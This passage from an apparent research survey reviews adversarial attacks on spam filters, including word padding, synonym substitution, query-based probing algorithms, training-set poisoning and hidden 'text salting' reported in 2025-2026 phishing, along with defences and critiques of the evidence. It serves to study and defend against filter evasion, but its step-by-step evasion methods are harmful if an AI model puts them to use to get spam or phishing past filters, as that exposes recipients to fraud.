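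The attack works to the extent that the surrogate resembles the target filter. Rosenberg and colleagues report that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another, even one trained on different data, and that the reasons are unknown. Lowd and Meek nearly use a surrogate when they rank words by how much more often each appears in public English than in spam, because naive Bayes computes its weights in a very similar way. The weakness is again that the attacker's ham may differ from the ham used to train the target. A surrogate trained on political news would treat "parliament" as strong evidence of ham, but a dentist's copy of SpamBayes may never have been trained on the word and would then ignore it.

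Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. The attacker knows what the system is for, and so what kind of data it learned from. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes affect the features. Changing the colour of the text, for instance, would achieve nothing against a filter that uses only the words.

### Whether published attacks assume too much

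Rosenberg and colleagues judge that five of the seven spam filtering attacks in their survey assume a reasonable amount of knowledge. One exception is a 2014 evasion attack by Biggio and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the filter's weights and adds the most effective good words. The other is a 2017 poisoning attack by Muñoz González and colleagues, in which the attacker can both read and add to the training set.

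Five out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rosenberg and colleagues generally count any black-box or grey-box attack as reasonable, so the rating largely follows from the label. Grey-box here means that the attacker has some limited knowledge of the filter, such as its features. The exception is the 2017 attack, which they label grey-box but rate as unreasonable. They rate the poisoning of SpamBayes as reasonable without listing any access to the training set, although they say that poisoning needs it. A reasonable rating therefore does not mean that an outsider could carry out the attack.

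*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares researchers' assumptions about attacks on AI in general with a survey of 271 AI practitioners. Researchers assumed that attackers could alter impractically large shares of the training data and make impractically many queries, but in practice outsiders often had only restricted access to training data and models. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) calls black-box attacks often the most feasible and realistic, but its black-box attacker can query the model and observe its responses, which is a considerable assumption for a company's own mail filter.

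Even so, there is a good argument for assuming that the attacker knows a lot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes successful attacks on seven published defences, recommends granting the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and query access. Huang and colleagues also caution against relying on secrecy, but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker makes the analysis too pessimistic. Someone testing whether a defence will last should assume a well-informed attacker, whereas someone estimating the risk from ordinary spammers should assume only the knowledge and access those spammers can get.

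### Why "black-box" is too coarse

*Obfuscated Gradients* also criticizes researchers for using "black-box" and similar words for different sets of assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attacks that use only the predicted label and call those that use a confidence score grey-box. Kuleshov and colleagues' attack on spam filters chooses replacement words partly by how they change the score, which makes it grey-box by that definition, but Rosenberg and colleagues call it black-box in their text and grey-box in their table.

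*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and replaces the single label "black-box" with separate questions about whether the attacker can query the model, how detailed the model's answers are, and how much data the attacker starts with and how good it is. The detail of the answers matters a great deal for a spam filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spam message scores 5 points above the threshold of a naive Bayes filter and the attacker adds a word with a weight of −3. The message is still 2 points above the threshold and is still classified as spam, so the attacker can tell that the word helped only if the filter returns scores.

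- With a yes or no, the attacker learns only that the message is still spam. A useless word would have produced the same answer.
- With a numerical score, the attacker sees the total fall by 3 and so knows the word's weight. Measuring 1,000 words takes 1,001 tests, one for the original message and one for each word.
- With a score for every word, the attacker can put all 1,000 words in one message and read off every weight.

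An attacker who gets only a yes or no from the filter must first find a message close to the threshold, and query algorithms for such attacks do this. SpamBayes' "unsure" label reveals slightly more because it marks a second threshold. SpamBayes doesn't score a message as a simple sum of its word scores, so a change in the message score doesn't directly give a word's score. A filter built on a language model has no fixed word weights, so a result from one message may not hold for the next.

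These kinds of feedback also differ in how easily an outsider can get them. Anyone with an account can see which folder a message landed in, but they can see a numerical score only if the filter displays it or writes it into the message. Scores for every word usually come from the attacker's own surrogate filter, so their quality is limited by the mail it was trained on.

More detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a better attack with current methods. Suya and colleagues built the best attack so far for settings where the classifier returns its top few scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label.

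### Matching goals to attacks

The table gives the least that each attack requires. "Sending mail" means sending mail that passes the sender checks, which every row requires.

| Goal | Minimum knowledge | Minimum access | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | The victim's language | Sending mail | Random-word padding |
| Advertising | Word frequencies in ordinary text and in spam | Sending mail | Good-word attack with guessed words |
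| Advertising or fraud | A list of candidate words | A yes or no on test messages | Good-word attack with tested words |
| Advertising or fraud | Words with similar meanings | A numerical score on test messages | Replacing words to lower the spam score |
| Advertising or fraud | The filter's weights | Sending mail | Good-word attack with the most effective words |
| Fraud on chosen people | How such messages normally read | Sending mail | Writing the fraud as ordinary business mail |
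| Advertising in a later campaign | The words of the planned advertisement | Mail that the filter learns as ham | Poisoning that makes those words look like ham |
| Making the filter useless | The victim's language | Mail that the filter learns as spam | Dictionary attack |
| Blocking a particular message | Some of its words | Mail that the filter learns as spam | Focused attack |

Feedback can make up for missing knowledge. An attacker who can test words against the filter doesn't need samples of the victim's ham, because the results show which words help. But even an attacker who knows every weight in a filter can't poison it without getting mail into the training set. An organisation that keeps all its mail confidential but trains on everything it receives is still open to the dictionary attack, for which the attacker only needs to know what language the organisation uses. Knowing more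 about the victim's vocabulary mainly makes that attack more efficient, since the attacker can leave out words that the victim's correspondents never use.

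## Getting spam through without seeing the filter's decisions

A sender who never learns what the filter did with a message can still guess which words will help. In a good-word attack, the spammer adds words typical of ham to a spam message, and their negative weights offset the positive weights of the sales pitch. Lowd and Meek call the version without feedback a passive attack. They worked out how many words it needs against a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. The filter experiments on guessed words and synonyms date from 2004 to 2008, so they show how the attacks work but not how Gmail or Microsoft 365 would perform against them today.

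### Three ways of guessing words

The crudest method is random-word padding, in which the spammer adds random dictionary words to the message. A spammer can also add the most frequent words in ordinary English, or the words with the highest ratio of frequency in ordinary English to frequency in spam. Lowd and Meek call this last method a frequency ratio attack.

To compare the methods, they set both filters to a false positive rate of 10% and rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If each word has a weight of −0.01, a spammer would need 100 of them. The table gives the number of words needed from each source.

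| Words taken from | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary, at random | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Most frequent in Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent in written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent in spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent on Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Highest ratio, Reuters news to spam | 112 | 735 |
| Highest ratio, written English to spam | 133 | 305 |
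| Highest ratio, spoken English to spam | 159 | 256 |
| Highest ratio, Usenet to spam | 257 | 149 |

Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. On the naive Bayes filter, 132 random words would push the median blocked message another full point above the threshold. Lowd and Meek attribute this to most email already being spam, much of which contained random words. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, add that ham uses a more restricted vocabulary, so an uncommon word is more likely to have appeared in spam.

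Each frequent word helps only a little, presumably because spam uses these words too. In seven of the eight cases, getting the median message past the filter takes more words than the list contains (1,000, or 865 for Usenet). The spammer would therefore run out of words if the filter checks only whether a word is present, since repeating them adds nothing. The frequency ratio works much better because it moves words that are also common in spam down the list.

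Lowd and Meek extrapolated these numbers from the typical weight of the words on each list and didn't run passively padded messages through the filters. The extrapolation is reasonable for filters that add up weights, but it describes the median message, and less blatant spam would need fewer words. The numbers also depend on the 10% false positive rate. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, as one would expect, since a higher threshold leaves a smaller gap for the added words to close. A filter that must almost never block ham would need an even higher threshold.

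Lowd and Meek report in their abstract that adding 150 words or fewer gets half of the blocked spam past either filter. This is true only if the spammer uses words from Reuters or written English against naive Bayes and from Usenet against maximum entropy, and a spammer without feedback may not know which filter the victim has. The safest choice would be spoken English or Usenet, since about 260 words from either source are enough to get half of the blocked spam past both filters.

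### Why the best word list depends on the filter

In the frequency ratio results, the four corpora rank in exactly opposite orders against the two filters. Reuters is the best corpus against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, Usenet is the reverse, and written and spoken English swap second and third place. Lowd and Meek report the reversal between best and worst but don't explain it. It probably results from how each filter sets its weights.

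Naive Bayes weighs each word separately, using nearly the same comparison that the attacker uses to rank words. A word that occurs in only a handful of ham messages and in no spam still gets a clearly negative weight. The naive Bayes weights show sharp spikes made up of such words. News articles use many words that are rare in spam, so the Reuters list probably contained many of them.

Maximum entropy training sets all the weights together and penalises large ones. A word gets a large weight only if it helps to separate many training messages, so a word seen a few times stays near zero. This makes the weights very uneven. The most negative was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, although the average negative weight was about −0.02 in both. The attacker therefore needs to find the few words with large negative weights, which are probably words that people use often in email. The Usenet list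 contained only common words from online discussion, so it would be a good source of them. The same list does worse against naive Bayes because common words also occur in spam, which makes their ratios less extreme.

List length may explain part of the difference. Lowd and Meek took the top 250 words from Usenet and the top 1,000 from each of the other sources, so the other lists include lower-ranked words.

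### Padding one message for SpamBayes, CRM114 and POPFile

Wittel and Wu tested padded messages on two real filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a year before Lowd and Meek's work. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages, and CRM114 on only those it misclassified, as its documentation recommends. They then made 1,000 versions of one very short spam message, an advertisement for spyware removal, for each amount of padding. The padding came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed.

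CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did not, as these counts out of 1,000 show:

| Words added | Dictionary words: ham / unsure / spam | Common words: ham / unsure / spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 / 516 / 484 | 0 / 984 / 16 |
| 100 | 0 / 978 / 22 | 943 / 57 / 0 |
| 200 | 269 / 731 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 400 | 858 / 142 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |

Common words did about as well as four times as many dictionary words. It is surprising that dictionary words worked at all, since they backfired in Lowd and Meek's calculation. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training mail or scoring could explain why their result contradicted earlier work. Using a short message may also have helped, because a dozen or so words contain little evidence of spam for the padding to outweigh.

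Adding common words raised the spam score on CRM114, and the median score rose steadily as Wittel and Wu added more. They suspect the padding happened to create word sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. The experiment shows that padding can beat one filter and fail completely against another, but it used only one original message, so it doesn't give a general success rate for either.

A filter that counts every repetition of a word is open to a much simpler attack. POPFile, another Bayesian filter, worked this way in 2006. Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a spam message that POPFile had blocked and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In the user's mail, "one" was almost neutral, with a ham probability of 0.536 against 0.464 for spam, but POPFile applied this slight preference 1,000 times and classified the message as ham. The original odds were about 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam, and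 each "one" multiplied them by 0.464/0.536, or about 0.87, so roughly 61 copies would have been enough.

This attack doesn't require knowing the victim's vocabulary. Of the 100 most common English words that POPFile didn't already ignore, between 50% and 80% leaned towards ham in the mail of the long-time users examined, so a single guess would work at least half the time. The filter can easily counter the attack by capping the number of times it counts a word, or by ignoring words close to neutral. SpamBayes already did both in effect, since it counted a word only once per message and discarded near-neutral scores.

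### Replacing spam words with synonyms

Padding a message with unrelated words leaves its spam words in place, and the block of padding can itself reveal that the message is spam. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), replaced the spam words instead. They trained a surrogate, their own copy of SpamAssassin, on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 ham messages and read each word's spam probability from it. For every word above a chosen probability, a program looked up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and normally substituted the one with the lowest spam probability. Other software identified which sense of the word the message used.

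The surrogate's scores are useful only if spam vocabulary changes slowly, so Karlberger and colleagues used three public archives to compare the 100 most frequent tokens in spam from different months of 2006. On average, about 80 of the 100 stayed the same from one month to another. This supports their assumption about spam, but they didn't compare different victims' ham.

They tested the method on 100 spam messages from May 2007, after converting them to plain text and removing all headers except the subject line. The table gives the number that got through.

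| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms for words above 80% | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Synonyms for words above 60% | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| The same, choosing synonyms at random | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Synonyms for words above 60%, plus look-alike characters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the spam that got past DSPAM, a filter that relies heavily on its Bayesian score. SpamAssassin and Gmail let through only seven or eight more messages than before, a small difference in a sample of 100. The attack did badly affect SpamAssassin's Bayesian component. The share of messages given its highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share given its lowest rose from 10% to 25%. But that component could add at most 3.5 points towards a spam threshold of 5, while a single blocklisted link sometimes added more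 than 10. Karlberger and colleagues think Gmail probably also relied on evidence outside the text.

Replacing words with synonyms makes spam somewhat harder to read. The program tried to replace 36 words per message at the 60% setting and found no synonym for 23% of them. It finds none for a brand name such as "Viagra", and swapping letters for similar characters barely helped. Some replacements were absurd, such as "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go", and one diet advertisement came out with the phrase "weight passing results". Karlberger and colleagues suggest that a person could pick out the versions that read well, which would take little work per recipient if the spammer then sent those versions to millions of people. Language models have since made fluent rewording much easier.

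### Retraining on padded spam

Good words stop working once the filter has been trained on enough spam that contains them. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective response, though they tested it against word lists built with feedback from the filter, which are more dangerous than lists built without it. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and padded the spam in one half with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. They added words to each message until it got through, and used the original version if 100 words weren't enough. They then added this half to the training data, duplicating the messages to give them more weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half.

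Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%, depending on the filter and the list. After retraining, the filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked without an attack, with differences of less than 1.5%. The maximum entropy filter had been the more vulnerable of the two, but it recovered just as well.

The attacker in this experiment never changed the word list. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) got a similar recovery after adding only 10 good words to half of the spam in the training set. With 30 words, padding made spam easier to catch. They note that this works only if the new spam contains the same good words as the spam used for training. An attacker can respond by switching to new words, and Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that a filter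 can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. A sender without feedback is at a further disadvantage because they can't tell when a list has stopped working.

Training a filter on the plain version of a spam message doesn't reliably stop padded versions. Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on their original short message and repeated the test. With 100 common words added, 735 of the 1,000 versions still passed as ham, down from 943 before this training. The defender therefore needs labelled copies of the padded messages, and some of the spam will have reached users before those labels exist.

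Retraining on padded messages may also cause the filter to block ham, because attackers pad spam with words that people use in legitimate mail, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Wittel and Wu called for tests of how such retraining affects false positives. An attacker might even want the filter to block legitimate mail, in which case the padding also serves to poison the training data.

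### Judging a message in segments

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a filter that doesn't need training on examples of the attack. It splits each message into segments and classifies the message as spam if any segment looks like spam. This is multiple-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to whole messages and the filter has to infer which segment made a message spam. Good words can still make one segment look legitimate without offsetting the evidence of spam in another.

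The outcome depends heavily on how the filter splits the message. The simplest method cuts it into an upper and a lower half. Another uses the training data to sort the words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups and treats each group as a segment. Two other methods compare the message with the average spam and the average ham in the training set to derive a spam-like and a ham-like version of it.

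Jorgensen and colleagues used 36,674 messages from a public collection, sorted by date into 11 batches. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half the spam in each test batch. They fixed precision (the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam) at 0.9 and measured recall (the share of all spam that the filter catches).

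| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 words added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segments by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Upper and lower half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Comparison with averages, by projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with averages, by subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine, whole message | 0.984 | 0.531 |
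| Naive Bayes, whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Since only half of the spam contained padding, a recall of 0.500 means that naive Bayes missed almost all of the padded messages. If unpadded spam was caught at the same rate as before, the method that splits by type of word still caught about nine in ten padded messages. Logistic regression is the same kind of model as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, so its large drop in performance is consistent with their finding.

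The attacker's word list in this test was quite realistic in that Jorgensen and colleagues ranked words from the whole collection without regard to the 500 features the filters used. Only about 10% of the added words affected the score. However, the list came from the same collection as the victim's mail, which gave this attacker better ham than a spammer working from old news articles would have.

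Even without an attack, the best splitting method missed 3.7% of spam, against 1.4% for logistic regression on the whole message. Ignoring ham-like and neutral words made the filter immune to padding, but its recall never rose above 0.757, so a filter can't simply discard them. A rule that blocks a message because of one segment could also block ham that quotes spam. At a precision of 0.9, one blocked message in ten is legitimate, far too many for a working mail service. The results are therefore more useful for comparing the filters than for predicting how any of them would perform in use.

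An attacker can adapt to the split into halves by scattering the good words through the text. When Jorgensen and colleagues put three good words before and after every six words of the message, recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506. Scattering doesn't work against the split by type of word, which ignores position. Replacing words with synonyms might work, because it removes words from the spam-like segment instead of adding to the ham-like one, but Jorgensen and colleagues didn't test this.

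In one test, the attacker knew the training set and the chosen features, and added every useful good word to every spam message. Splitting by type of word still caught 74% of the spam, compared with about 6% for logistic regression, but its precision dropped to 0.77. The paper considers all the filters defeated for practical purposes, but calls such complete knowledge unrealistic.

### Hidden text in mail of 2025 and 2026

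The length of the padding was an obstacle for the attacker in Lowd and Meek's study, because a reader who finds a thousand stray words in an advertisement is unlikely to buy anything. Attackers can largely avoid this problem by hiding the words. An email written in HTML, the language of web pages, can set them in a font of size zero or in the colour of the background, so that they are invisible to the recipient but still present for a filter that reads the message's source.

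Security companies still often report such text, usually calling it "text salting". Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025 and calls the practice widespread. In one example, a fake PayPal message contained the invisible sentence "Great news, we've got your order". In another, hidden French words in an English phishing message misled Microsoft's language detection. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million retail-themed phishing messages with hidden text since April 2026.

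The choice of words has changed as well. *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (Bertiger and Wescott, 2026) describes a fake cloud storage notice with the small print of a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside it. Bertiger and Wescott trace the small print to public websites that archive marketing email. Lowd and Meek assumed that an ordinary spammer couldn't easily get ham, but these archives hold plenty of one kind, bulk mail that people agreed to receive. Another message, disguised as a health insurance announcement, contained a passage from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott class both messages as prompt injection, text planted to mislead an AI model. But the method is essentially a good-word attack that uses whole paragraphs, since neither passage contains instructions to a model.

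It is much less clear whether the padding works. Sublime Security, where Bertiger and Wescott work, caught both messages, partly from signals outside the hidden text such as suspicious links and a first-time sender. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, Wescott said that they hadn't seen the method succeed, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. Barracuda's million messages are also ones it detected. A company can't count the messages it missed, so these figures show that attackers keep using hidden text but not how often it succeeds. All of these companies also sell protection against it.

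*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a Microsoft finding that spammers put invisible characters inside suspicious words so that filters wouldn't recognise them. Unlike adding good words, this hides evidence of spam without adding evidence of ham. According to Techno-Science's *These invisible characters fool some anti-phishing filters*, Microsoft's tools detected more than 1.3 million such messages on 9 February 2026, and other checks caught over 99% of the messages observed. Padding can also have purposes other than making a message look legitimate. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a 2.5 MB phishing attachment padded with a huge block of identical bytes, which would make the file look less normal.

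A filter can counter hidden text directly by removing it before classification or by classifying only what the recipient would see. Cisco Talos recommends removing it, but notes that legitimate mail hides content too. Marketing messages contain invisible tracking images, and many emails carry several layouts and display the one that fits the screen. Removing only the hidden text therefore avoids most of the harm of blocking every message that contains hidden content, which would stop a good deal of legitimate mail.

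To strip hidden text, the filter must determine what a person can see. In the insurance message, the attacker set the novel in small, pale blue type on a background of almost the same colour. A rule that looks for text of size zero or text that exactly matches the background would have missed it.

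## Getting spam through by testing messages on the filter

A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which folder they land in. Lowd and Meek call a good-word attack that uses these tests an active attack. In their experiments, about 30 well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. Without test messages, the attacker needed up to 150 words for the same result, even with the best public word list for each filter.

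The simplest approach is to send thousands of copies of a spam message, each with a few random words added, and keep the words from the copies that get through. But if the filter blocks every copy, the attacker learns almost nothing. Lowd and Meek's algorithms avoid this by first building a message so close to the filter's threshold that adding one good word can get it through.

### Finding a message near the threshold

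The attacker starts with a ham message that the filter accepts and a spam message that it blocks. They remove words from the ham message one at a time, skipping any that also occur in the spam, and then add the missing spam words one at a time, testing the message after every change. These changes turn the ham message into the spam message, so the filter must start blocking it at some point. The last accepted message and the first blocked one differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold.

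In this invented example, a filter assigns weights to five words: "pills" +20, "winner" +10, "cheap" +6, "Tuesday" −5 and "meeting" −15. It blocks any message that scores above 23. The attacker wants to deliver a message containing "pills", "cheap" and "winner", which scores 36. The attacker starts from a ham message containing "meeting" and "Tuesday".

| Words in the test message | Score, which the attacker can't see | Result |
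| --- | --- | --- |
| meeting, Tuesday | −20 | Ham |
| Tuesday | −5 | Ham |
| none | 0 | Ham |
| pills | 20 | Ham |
| pills, cheap | 26 | Spam |

The attacker now has a barely blocked message, "pills, cheap". Adding "Tuesday" lowers its score to 21 and the filter accepts the message, so "Tuesday" is a good word.

The First-N algorithm adds dictionary words to the barely blocked message, one per test and in the order they come, until it has found N good words. If N is 1 and "Tuesday" comes before "meeting", the attacker ends up with "Tuesday", which is too weak to get the original message through.

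Best-N looks for the strongest good words, using spammy words as yardsticks. Adding "winner" to the barely accepted message, "pills", gets it blocked, which shows that "winner" counts towards spam. The attacker then adds "winner" to the barely blocked message and tests each good word with it. "Meeting" lowers the score from 36 to 21 and the filter accepts the message, but "Tuesday" lowers it only to 31 and the message stays blocked, so "meeting" is the stronger word. With a real filter, the attacker repeats this with many yardsticks, each of which can split the remaining good words into a stronger and a weaker group. The algorithm stops when it has the N best words or when ten yardsticks in a row make no progress.

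Both algorithms can fail if the one word that differs between the two starting messages has a very large weight, because the messages may then lie so far from the threshold that hardly any other word changes how the filter classifies them. Lowd and Meek found this rare, and the attacker can start again from a different pair.

### How much the tests save

Lowd and Meek ran each algorithm 100 times against each of their two Hotmail filters, with 23,000 English words as candidates. The table shows how many added words get half of the blocked spam through, and how many tests it took on average to find those words.

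| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: tests | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best public word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first few thousand tests bring most of the benefit. Against the maximum entropy filter, First-N reduces the number of words a spammer must add by 129, using about 33 tests per word saved. Best-N saves another 11 words, at about 5,900 tests each. It needs so many because it tries every candidate word on both the barely blocked and the barely accepted message before ranking any of them, which takes about 46,000 tests for 23,000 words. Lowd and Meek suggest trying only the words with the best and worst frequency ratios, which would miss a few good words but avoid many useless tests.

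First-N often needed far fewer tests than its average. In over 60% of runs, it found 100 good words in under 1,000 tests.

Testing also changes which filter is weaker. Without feedback, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to defeat, but with feedback, even First-N did better against maximum entropy than Best-N did against naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter's few strongest good words are hard to guess but easy to find by testing. Lowd and Meek retrained this filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacker then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many tests, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might make it less vulnerable, but also less accurate on ordinary mail.

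### Finding nearly the cheapest change

A word list from First-N or Best-N works for many different spam messages. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead studies how many tests an attacker needs to find nearly the smallest change that gets a single message through, a problem it calls adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

To define "cheapest", they start from the message the spammer would most like to send, xᵃ, and give every altered version x a cost:

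a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

For a filter that checks which words are present, xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and aᵢ is the cost of adding or removing that word. Removing the product's name, for example, should have a higher cost than removing most other words. In the simplest case every aᵢ is 1, and the cost of a message is the number of words the spammer adds or removes. The minimal adversarial cost, MAC, is the lowest cost of any message the filter accepts.

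The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted message and may test any others. A class of filters is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds an accepted message whose cost is at most k times the MAC, using a number of tests that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, such as the number of features. Lowd and Meek prove that linear filters (those that add up weights, such as naive Bayes) are ACRE 2-learnable when each feature is either present or absent and every change has the same cost. The attacker can therefore always get a message accepted with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

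The algorithm starts from the accepted message and treats every difference from the ideal spam as a change. It undoes any change that isn't needed to get the message past the filter, and replaces two changes with a single different one wherever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step works.

A small example shows why the result can't be more than twice the minimum. Suppose the changes must lower the score by 12 points, four changes would be enough, and the algorithm has stopped at nine. The best of the four must be worth at least 3 points. None of the nine can be undone, so the eight weakest of them total less than 12 points, or under 1.5 each on average. The two weakest together are therefore worth less than 3 points. Replacing them with the best of the four would save a change and still get the message through, so the algorithm can't have stopped at nine. (The full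 proof also covers the case where the nine already include that change.)

The guarantee is tighter for features that can take any numerical value. Even when changes to different features have different costs, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any positive ε, by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

The attacker can find a disguise that needs few changes without learning the whole filter. They also don't have to work out whether any pair of test messages could reveal the sign of a given word's weight. That problem is NP-complete when the filter records only whether each word is present, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

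Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of the algorithm on the same two filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The table gives medians.

| Words the attacker may use | Naive Bayes: changes | Naive Bayes: tests | Maximum entropy: changes | Maximum entropy: tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
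| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

Over half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more. Using a list of 1,000 words instead of the full dictionary worked nearly as well and took about a tenth as many tests. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting pair of messages that differed by one word, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think an attacker could usually get around this by starting from different messages.

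Disguising one message takes thousands of tests, while First-N can produce a reusable list with fewer. The result is more important as a warning to designers, since it proves that an attacker can learn enough from a linear filter's yes-or-no answers to evade it with few changes to a message. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to filters for which either the accepted or the blocked messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. It assumes that the filter doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek likewise leave open whether what an attacker learns about a filter remains useful after retraining.

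### Changing words and characters against neural filters

An attacker can measure how strongly a neural filter associates a word with spam, even though the filter has no fixed list of word weights. Hotoğlu and colleagues tested this on six filters: an LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones; a CNN, which detects short patterns of words; a plain "dense" network; an LSTM with an attention layer, which learns which words to emphasise; a transformer; and DistilBERT, a small transformer already trained on a large amount of text. They used the public email collections SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007.

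Their most effective method sends each word to the LSTM filter as a separate message and records its spam probability, which takes one test per word. The attack then alters the words with the highest probabilities. On the Enron mail, it selected 3% of the words in the collection, and when it changed characters, it changed 30% of those in each selected word. The table gives each filter's accuracy in per cent.

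| Filter | Unaltered mail | Unknown token | Inserted characters | Synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 98.56 | 55.38 | 64.43 | 96.34 |
| Dense network | 98.40 | 81.08 | 79.36 | 96.83 |
| CNN | 98.90 | 88.82 | 77.11 | 97.14 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08 | 76.32 | 79.88 | 97.42 |
| Transformer | 97.17 | 85.60 | 85.41 | 96.57 |
| DistilBERT | 97.31 | 55.38 | 63.67 | 93.82 |

The experiment replaced the chosen words with an unknown token, the placeholder that a model uses for any word outside its vocabulary. A spammer would instead have to write something that the model fails to recognise. Inserting stray characters is closer to what a spammer could do, and it harmed most of the filters about as much. Replacing the words with synonyms had little effect, partly because many of them had no synonyms.

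Under the unknown-token attack, the LSTM probably missed almost all spam. Hotoğlu and colleagues report 3,006 "false positives" for it, up from 39 before the attack. They attribute the increase to the filter labelling more spam as ham, so they appear to use the term for missed spam, although it usually means blocked ham. If so, the LSTM missed 3,006 of 3,247 spam messages, or 93%, and its accuracy was still 55.38% only because it classified nearly all the ham correctly. The CNN missed 23% of spam under the same attack, and the LSTM missed 7% when the attack used synonyms. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the totals don't match the paper's count of 3,434 spam and 3,309 ham messages in the test set.

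Accuracy can also fall because of errors that don't help a spammer. Another method in the paper chooses words by replacing each one in turn with the unknown token and measuring the effect. It cut the dense network's accuracy to 74.88%. If the columns are read the same way, that network missed 11 spam messages, fewer than before the attack, but blocked 1,683 of 3,497 ham messages.

The word scores all came from the LSTM, so the damage to the other five filters shows how well the attack transfers. DistilBERT did as badly as the LSTM under the unknown-token attack, although the attacker had never tested a word on it. This suggests that an attacker could measure words on their own LSTM and use the results against other filters. However, all the filters had trained on mail from the same collection, which gives the attacker a considerable advantage. Attacking the LSTM directly requires a numerical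 score for every word, which an ordinary user doesn't get. A third method uses the weights inside the attention layer. The paper calls all its attacks black-box, but an outsider could get those weights only from a surrogate model.

Hotoğlu and colleagues also tried a good-word attack that adds a whole ham sentence to each spam message. Accuracy stayed above 91% for five of the six filters. The table lists 59.34% for the sixth, a CNN, but that figure is probably in the wrong row, because all the errors are on ham, which this attack doesn't change.

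The more recent *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested text-message filters against both visible and invisible changes. Three older kinds of classifier (random forest, support vector machine and LightGBM) fell below 20% accuracy under every attack, but BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, held up well against visible changes. DistilBERT's collapse on the Enron mail is therefore weak evidence about pre-trained filters in general. The two studies used different models, kinds of message and ways of choosing the changes, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

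### Whether the altered message still works on the reader

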